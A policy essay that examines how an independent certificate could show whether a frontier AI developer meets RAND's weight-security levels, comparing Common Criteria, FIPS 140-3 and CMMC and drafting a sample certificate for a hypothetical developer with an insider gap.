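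Brundage and colleagues apply several lessons that emerged slowly under the older regimes. They want findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the developer to pay the auditors. They also propose a body to audit the auditors, modeled on the one that oversees US accounting firms. Several authors work for organizations that evaluate AI models and would presumably get more work under such a system, but these safeguards would make it harder for those organizations to do the work badly.

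Separating the two scales would make a certificate much more informative, because a reader who saw "SL3, examined at AAL-2" would know both which attackers the developer should be able to stop and how thoroughly the auditors checked. But having two scales might also confuse people. The SL5 draft already has its own five-level scale for vetting staff, and a developer could have three or four different kinds of "level 4". Buyers who misread "EAL4" as a measure of security could misread "AAL-3" just as easily.

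AAL-1 would be close to useless for checking how a developer protects its model weights. Testing a model through its public interface can reveal whether it helps with cyberattacks, but not who can copy it. The evidence about the company at that level consists mostly of written statements, an organization chart and a few interviews. AAL-2 is the first level at which auditors are expected to catch basic failures of security controls, and only at AAL-3 would they directly verify everything important about how the company protects its information. A developer that followed the recommendation for all frontier companies could therefore pass its audit without anyone having checked whether its security controls work.

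The higher levels also conflict with strong security because each auditor with deep access is another person whom a state could bribe or threaten. AAL-3 calls for a lead auditor with many subcontractors and access to every model. The SL5 draft would keep almost everyone away from the weights and require the highest clearance for anyone entering the protected area unescorted. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises. That would help, but auditors who examine an SL5 system would need the same vetting as the staff who run it, and the SL5 draft expresses doubt that private vetting is good enough.

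The assurance levels also measure how well an auditor can detect a company that cheats, rather than how well the company resists attack. The methods listed for each level do not include an attempt to steal the weights. An honest developer could give its auditors everything they asked for at AAL-4 and still have a flaw that a skilled team would find in a month. An audit of a RAND level would therefore also need its own version of the Common Criteria vulnerability analysis.

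## What a certificate for a RAND security level would have to show

Customers, insurers and governments can't inspect a developer's defenses themselves, so they need someone else to do it and report the result. A certificate that says "SL3" would serve that purpose if six things were true:

- Two competent assessors would read the requirements for SL3 the same way.
- The scope includes every place from which someone could get the weights.
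- The evidence concerns the attackers that SL3 should stop.
- Competent assessors exist who don't depend on the developer.
- The finding stays true long enough to be useful.
- Readers can tell what the assessors found.

### Requirements that two assessors would read alike

FIPS 140-3 is the best precedent because its laboratories check similar devices against one fixed list of requirements. Common Criteria evaluators judge how much effort an attack takes, and they can reach quite different scores.

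An assessor of an AI developer would face the harder kind of judgment. RAND's summary of SL3 calls for "effective" honeypots (decoy systems that attract intruders) and an "elite external team" of testers with "substantial funding". Two assessors could count the same honeypots and disagree about whether they are effective. The definition of SL3 is also ambiguous. An SL3 system can likely stop "cybercrime syndicates or insider threats", so a developer with weak defenses against its own staff could argue that stopping cybercrime syndicates is enough. RAND evidently means both, since its SL3 list combines the measures needed against each group.

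RAND also defines the level by its outcome but describes it through a list of measures, and accepts that a developer's best setup may differ from the list. An assessor who checks off measures could therefore fail a developer that another assessor, judging the outcome, would pass. In interviews by Mitch and colleagues, a security manager liked the detailed rules for classified contracts because they were unambiguous, while others complained that detailed rules ignore differences between sites. Looser rules leave more to the auditor's subjective view of what is enough.

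With perhaps a dozen developers to certify, two teams could examine each developer separately and compare their verdicts to measure how often assessors disagree. Brundage and colleagues suggest using agreement between auditors as a measure of audit quality, and suggest an oversight body could have a second auditor repeat an audit. Repeat examinations would have been unaffordable for the 80,000 companies under CMMC, but a dozen developers would need only a dozen. If the teams often disagreed about who had reached SL3, someone would need to rewrite the requirements before anyone issued a certificate.

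### Every copy of the weights

The Windows 2000 evaluation shows how a vendor can set a scope that excludes the conditions in which customers actually use the product. CMMC is a better precedent because its scope includes the systems that handle the protected information.

Defining "the model" is hard for an AI developer. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers keep many versions, including training snapshots, internal research models, versions tuned for particular customers, and sometimes weights in a data center that a customer controls. They warn that an audit can examine the best-behaved system and miss a riskier one. A snapshot from the last week of training may be worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model, so a certificate for "Model A" should cover every set of weights that would give a thief most of Model A's capability.

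Some of those copies may be on researchers' own hardware. Thiergart said in May 2025 that weights were sometimes still stored there, including on laptops, though she expected developers to move them into data centers. Attackers can also get in through suppliers. The blog post *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorized group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access that the company had given a contractor. The account is secondhand, and using a model is different from stealing its weights, but an assessor who looked only at the company's own employees would miss a route like this.

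An assessor can't prove that a developer's inventory lists every copy of the model weights. But terabytes of data are hard to hide, so the assessor could search the developer's storage for files of about the right size and check them against the inventory. Even one unlisted copy would be a reason to distrust the whole inventory.

### Trying to steal the weights

Common Criteria is a precedent for testing against a stated attacker, because its evaluators score the effort each attack needs. FIPS 140-3 and CMMC are poor precedents for this, since their assessors mainly check whether the required protections are in place.

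RAND describes an OC3 operation as roughly the work of ten experienced professionals over several months with a budget of up to $1 million, so an auditor could hire a team of that size to attack the developer. One failed attack would be weak evidence of security, because an operation with a 50 percent chance of success would still fail half the time. To show with 95 percent confidence that the chance of success was below 10 percent, an auditor would need 29 independent operations to fail in a row. That could cost $29 million, and the developer's systems would change long before the last test.

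Auditors can learn more from each test if the testers start with some access to the developer's systems. RAND's summary of SL3 includes giving testers the design and the code, and testing for insider threats. One tester could start with a researcher's account and another with an administrator's stolen laptop. They would then spend their time testing the defenses closest to the weights instead of looking for a first way in.

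This method can also check whether the two security layers that SL3 requires are independent. Suppose each layer stops 80 percent of attacks. If they fail independently, 4 percent of attacks get through both (0.2 × 0.2). If one stolen password opens both, as many as 20 percent could get through. An auditor can let the testers past one layer and see whether that helps them get past the other.

The developer could store a terabyte of random numbers under the same rules as the model, and the testers could try to take that instead of the real weights. SL4 is the lowest level at which RAND's summaries list explicit attempts to extract weights. An SL3 certificate should require them too, because they are the most direct evidence an auditor can get.

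### Attackers whose methods are secret

At SL4 and SL5, the attackers are states, and the older certification schemes offer little help. Common Criteria's scoring can't distinguish OC4 attackers from OC5 attackers, and CMMC's government assessors don't have to find out whether an attacker could get in.

RAND identified eight ways to access weights that are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Many of the national security experts it consulted said the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and RAND assumes states also have methods that outside experts don't know about. A private tester could therefore try every published technique and still miss the one a state would use.

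The experts also disagreed about known methods. They gave fairly similar answers about ordinary hacking but very different ones about physical intrusion, tampering with suppliers and recruiting insiders, where states have large advantages. Two private auditors might therefore disagree on what to test.

Governments know more but have reasons not to share it. If an intelligence agency tells an auditor about an unknown flaw in a common product and the manufacturer fixes it, the agency can no longer use that flaw against its own targets. IFP, a US think tank, wants the NSA and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, to develop techniques for auditing AI companies' software and pass them on to the companies. This could partly avoid the conflict, because an agency can teach people how to look for flaws without revealing the ones it knows. The techniques would help with software, but an auditor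 would not learn from them how a foreign intelligence service recruits a data center technician.

Secrecy also affects who can take part. Thiergart said that US security clearances take too long for the AI industry and that a very high proportion of its technical staff are not US citizens. A cleared government team might therefore find a serious weakness and be unable to explain it fully to the engineers who have to fix it. To vet staff at SL5, Thiergart and colleagues suggest that developers may need classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new legal authority. Auditors would probably need the same.

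Developers already let the government assess their models. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reported in May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements, and the center had completed more than 40 assessments. Because these assessments examine models, they don't show that the center could judge whether a foreign state could steal one. Participation is also voluntary, so a developer could withdraw after a bad result.

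For SL4, the most workable arrangement is probably to split the audit between a government team and a private auditor. The government team would attack the developer and disclose only how long it tried, how many people it used and whether it reached the weights. The private auditor would examine everything else and issue the certificate. Readers would have to trust the government's account of its attack, and some foreign customers wouldn't. But a private firm that certified SL4 without government help might be relying on methods that criminals also have.

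It is too early to certify SL5. Current best practice at frontier developers falls short of it, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from IST, whose chief executive co-leads the SL5 group. Even if a developer claimed to have reached SL5, nobody could test the claim realistically, because an OC5 operation is far too large and expensive to imitate. An auditor could confirm that the developer had certain protections, but should not certify that they would stop an OC5 attacker.

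### A dozen clients

CMMC had too few assessors and let contractors choose and pay their own, which casts doubt on the assumption that enough independent assessors exist. Certifying AI developers would require far fewer people than CMMC does. If each of a dozen developers needed ten specialists for six months every year, the work would take 60 full-time specialists.

Finding those 60 could still be hard. Brundage and colleagues note that security testing has a more established supply of providers than other parts of AI auditing. But RAND's SL3 measures include a security team with concrete experience of state-level attackers, so developers would compete for the same people and could probably pay them more.

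Keeping the auditors independent would be harder. Brundage and colleagues cite benchmarks from other fields under which a client threatens an auditor's independence once it provides 10 or 15 percent of the firm's fees. If each developer used one firm, all paid the same, and the firms did no other work, a firm would need ten clients to stay within the 10 percent limit, or seven to stay within 15 percent. With only a dozen developers, at most one firm could meet either limit, so the rule would create a monopoly.

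Brundage and colleagues recognize the difficulty and suggest that AI may need a higher limit. They also mention another way to comply, which is to choose firms with many other clients, such as those that test banks. This would be better than raising the limit. The calculation should also include fees from a developer's owners and main investors. Otherwise, a firm could earn little from the developer but depend on fees from the cloud company that backs the developer.

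Many people who know frontier AI best also own shares in the developers. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Shares in private companies can be hard to sell quickly, so the ban would keep some former employees who know where the weaknesses are from leading audits. The paper sensibly allows recent employees to do narrow technical work under another lead auditor.

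A small auditing firm could also be sued for far more than its fee if thieves stole a model it had certified. Brundage and colleagues worry that the threat of such lawsuits could lead auditors to turn down the riskiest systems, which most need examining. Capping the auditor's liability would help, provided the cap did not protect careless auditors.

Auditors are a security risk. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, describe a stalemate in which developers restrict access because they fear leaks, and outside evaluators then lack the information they need. Their study, which Google supported, lists risks such as stolen credentials and access that continues after the work is finished. It concerns people who test models, but a firm that audits weight security could be an even better target, because its files would describe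 the weak points of every developer it had examined. Each developer should keep the files from its audit on its own premises and close the auditors' accounts when they leave.

### Attackers who improve

The FIPS queue is so long that a certificate can arrive too late, while Europe's EUCC scheme lets a vendor repair a certified product without waiting for a new examination. Both cases concern changes in the product, but with AI the attackers may also change unusually fast.

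The attacks that ten people can carry out with $1 million depend on their tools. Thiergart said in May 2025 that someone had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, which people had considered difficult for an AI model. With a better model, a criminal team might manage attacks that once required a state agency, and a developer could then drop below SL3 even if its defenses had not changed.

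A certificate should record which AI tools the testers used, and testers should repeat the tests when a much stronger tool becomes available. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change should require recertification. An oversight body could make that decision for all developers, so that none could argue that a new tool was unimportant in its own case.

### What to publish and what to keep secret

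Under Common Criteria, readers can find out what a certificate means because the Security Target is public. CMMC is a worse precedent because its assessment results are not public.

Full publication would be dangerous for an AI developer, because an unpatched server is much easier to attack once people know about it. Cryptographers have long and rightly held that a good cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, but that principle doesn't cover this kind of weakness. RAND accepts that companies have information about their security that they can't responsibly share, and its SL4 measures include designating details of the weight security system as sensitive.

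Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board, senior executives and, in some cases, regulators. The public would get a standard summary of the audit's scope, depth and conclusions, and the auditor would attest that the summary was fair. An arbitrator or standards body would settle disputes over what to leave out.

The list of exceptions is the hardest part to summarize, because leaving them out makes the developer look more secure than it is, while describing them fully shows a thief where to start. A reasonable rule would be to publish the consequence and keep the details confidential. For example, the summary could state that the certificate does not currently cover insiders. Customers need to know that, and it would reveal little to a foreign intelligence service, which would probably consider bribery anyway. The summary would leave out that four engineers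 can copy the weights without anyone's approval, since the service could use that detail to decide whom to bribe.

Publicly naming a developer that fails to comply, one of the penalties that Mitch and colleagues outline, would pressure the developer but also reveal that its weights were easier to steal. The auditor should report a failure to the regulator immediately, and to the public once the developer has fixed the problem or a fixed period, such as 60 days, has passed, whichever comes first. Without the time limit, a developer could keep a bad result secret by never fixing the problem.

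### One developer and four certificates

Suppose a developer claims, and believes, that its protection of Model A meets SL3. The developer stores the encrypted weights in its own data center and the keys in a hardware security module. A cloud partner runs copies for customers. Thirty researchers use the weights through an interface that prevents copying, but four engineers who repair the training software can bypass it. Any of the four could copy the whole model without another person's approval. The claim is false because SL3 requires protection against insiders.

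A certificate modeled on Common Criteria could read:

> Model A Weight Store, version 4.2, meets the claims in its Security Target, including resistance to OC3 attackers. Depth of examination: EAL4.

The developer wrote the Security Target, which covers only the storage cluster and assumes that authorized staff are honest. A reader who saw only the certificate would not know this, but could look it up with some effort. The evaluators would have examined some of the source code and seriously tried to break into the cluster, but they would have had no reason to consider the four engineers.

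A certificate modeled on FIPS 140-3 could read:

> Model A Protection Module, hardware 2.0, firmware 3.1. Storage: Level 3. Authentication: Level 4. Physical security: Level 3. Overall: Level 3.

The boundary contains only the storage servers and the HSM. Readers of the certificate would not learn that the partner and the engineers handle readable weights outside that boundary, or that nobody had tried to steal the weights. Many would also assume that "Level 3" meant RAND's SL3.

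A certificate modeled on CMMC could read:

> Model A enclave. Final Level 3 status, third-party assessment. Score: 100 out of 100. Valid for three years.

This assessor would have examined the partner and the engineers, because the assessment covers everywhere the weights go. But if the developer's security plan described the engineers' access as a lasting exception, the assessor could count the requirement as met. The developer could then show customers a certificate with a perfect score, while the public would see nothing.

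Even if all three certificates were accurate, a dishonest engineer could still take Model A. The fourth certificate, drafted below, lists separately what the others combine or omit. The draft is for a developer that has had 60 days to fix the problem and has not finished.

| Item | Public certificate | Confidential annex |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker class | Outside criminals in OC3: testers did not get the weights. Insiders in OC3: not covered | Results for each method of attack |
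| Scope | All versions of Model A, in storage, training, research, internal use and the partner's service | Every site, server group and account |
| Depth of examination | Ten testers worked for five months with source code and staff accounts. Assessors inspected both companies' sites | Attack plans and records, including attempts that nearly worked |
| Exceptions | One open exception affects insiders. Deadline: June 30, 2027 | The four engineers' roles and how they can bypass the interface |
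| Date | Examination ended March 1, 2027. Certificate expires March 1, 2028 | Dates of each test |
| Triggers for reassessment | A new partner or data center, a theft or serious attempt, a much stronger attack tool, or a missed deadline | The alarms and measurements that would reveal each change |

The auditor withholds SL3, but the certificate confirms the part of the claim that passed testing and lists what the developer still has to do. Once the engineers can no longer bypass the interface and the testers have checked the fix, the auditor could add insiders to the first row and award SL3.

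This format is much longer than "SL3", and a salesperson would be tempted to shorten it to "independently tested against organized crime". The certifying body could require every advertisement to link to the public entry, and forbid developers from advertising a level while an open exception affects any attacker that the level should stop. These rules would prevent the worst exaggerations, though many people would still remember only that the developer had a certificate.

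### The case against any certificate

Critics of certification could argue that even a rigorous certificate would make people feel safer than they should. RAND points out that US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft have all suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. Overconfidence could be especially harmful here because some developers' policies tie the security they recommend to a model's capabilities. A developer that wrongly believed it had reached SL4 might go ahead with a model it would otherwise have held back.

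Certification could also divert effort into paperwork. This does the most harm at a company with a small security team, because the people who know the systems well enough to document them are also the ones who could be fixing them. A security expert told Mitch and colleagues that organizations under rigid rules may complete the required steps and assume they are secure.

Developers could also treat the certified level as a ceiling. Mitch and colleagues cite a review that found the US government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade. A developer that met an equally outdated SL3 standard could keep its certificate and see no reason to do more. IST already thinks developers on their present path will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research. A certificate that made SL3 seem sufficient would delay them further.

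### The case for an imperfect one

Without a certificate, outsiders must for now rely on claims and estimates they can't check. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier developers at roughly SL3, slightly above Thiergart's estimate from 2025. Developers may have improved since, or one of the estimates may be wrong.

An examination can improve security even if the certificate is imperfect. Mitch and colleagues found that auditors in many regimes help companies close gaps as well as report them. Common requirements can also make security spending less of a competitive disadvantage, provided each company trusts that its rivals face the same requirements, which is hard to achieve when every developer assesses itself.

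The objection about paperwork is much weaker if the examination consists largely of attempts to steal the weights, because good documents won't stop a tester. Short expiry dates and regular revisions would raise the security that a certificate requires, though a committee of developers might resist them. The most serious objection is that a certificate can give false comfort, but this applies mainly to the public label. A government could require the examination, send the results to a regulator and the company's board, and issue no certificate. That would avoid misleading the public, but customers couldn't favor more secure developers, and developers could still advertise levels that nobody had confirmed.

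If nobody had examined the developer in the example, it would have gone on claiming SL3 in good faith, and the four engineers would have kept their access. Even the CMMC-style assessment, with its misleading perfect score, would have given an outsider a reason to ask why the engineers needed that access.
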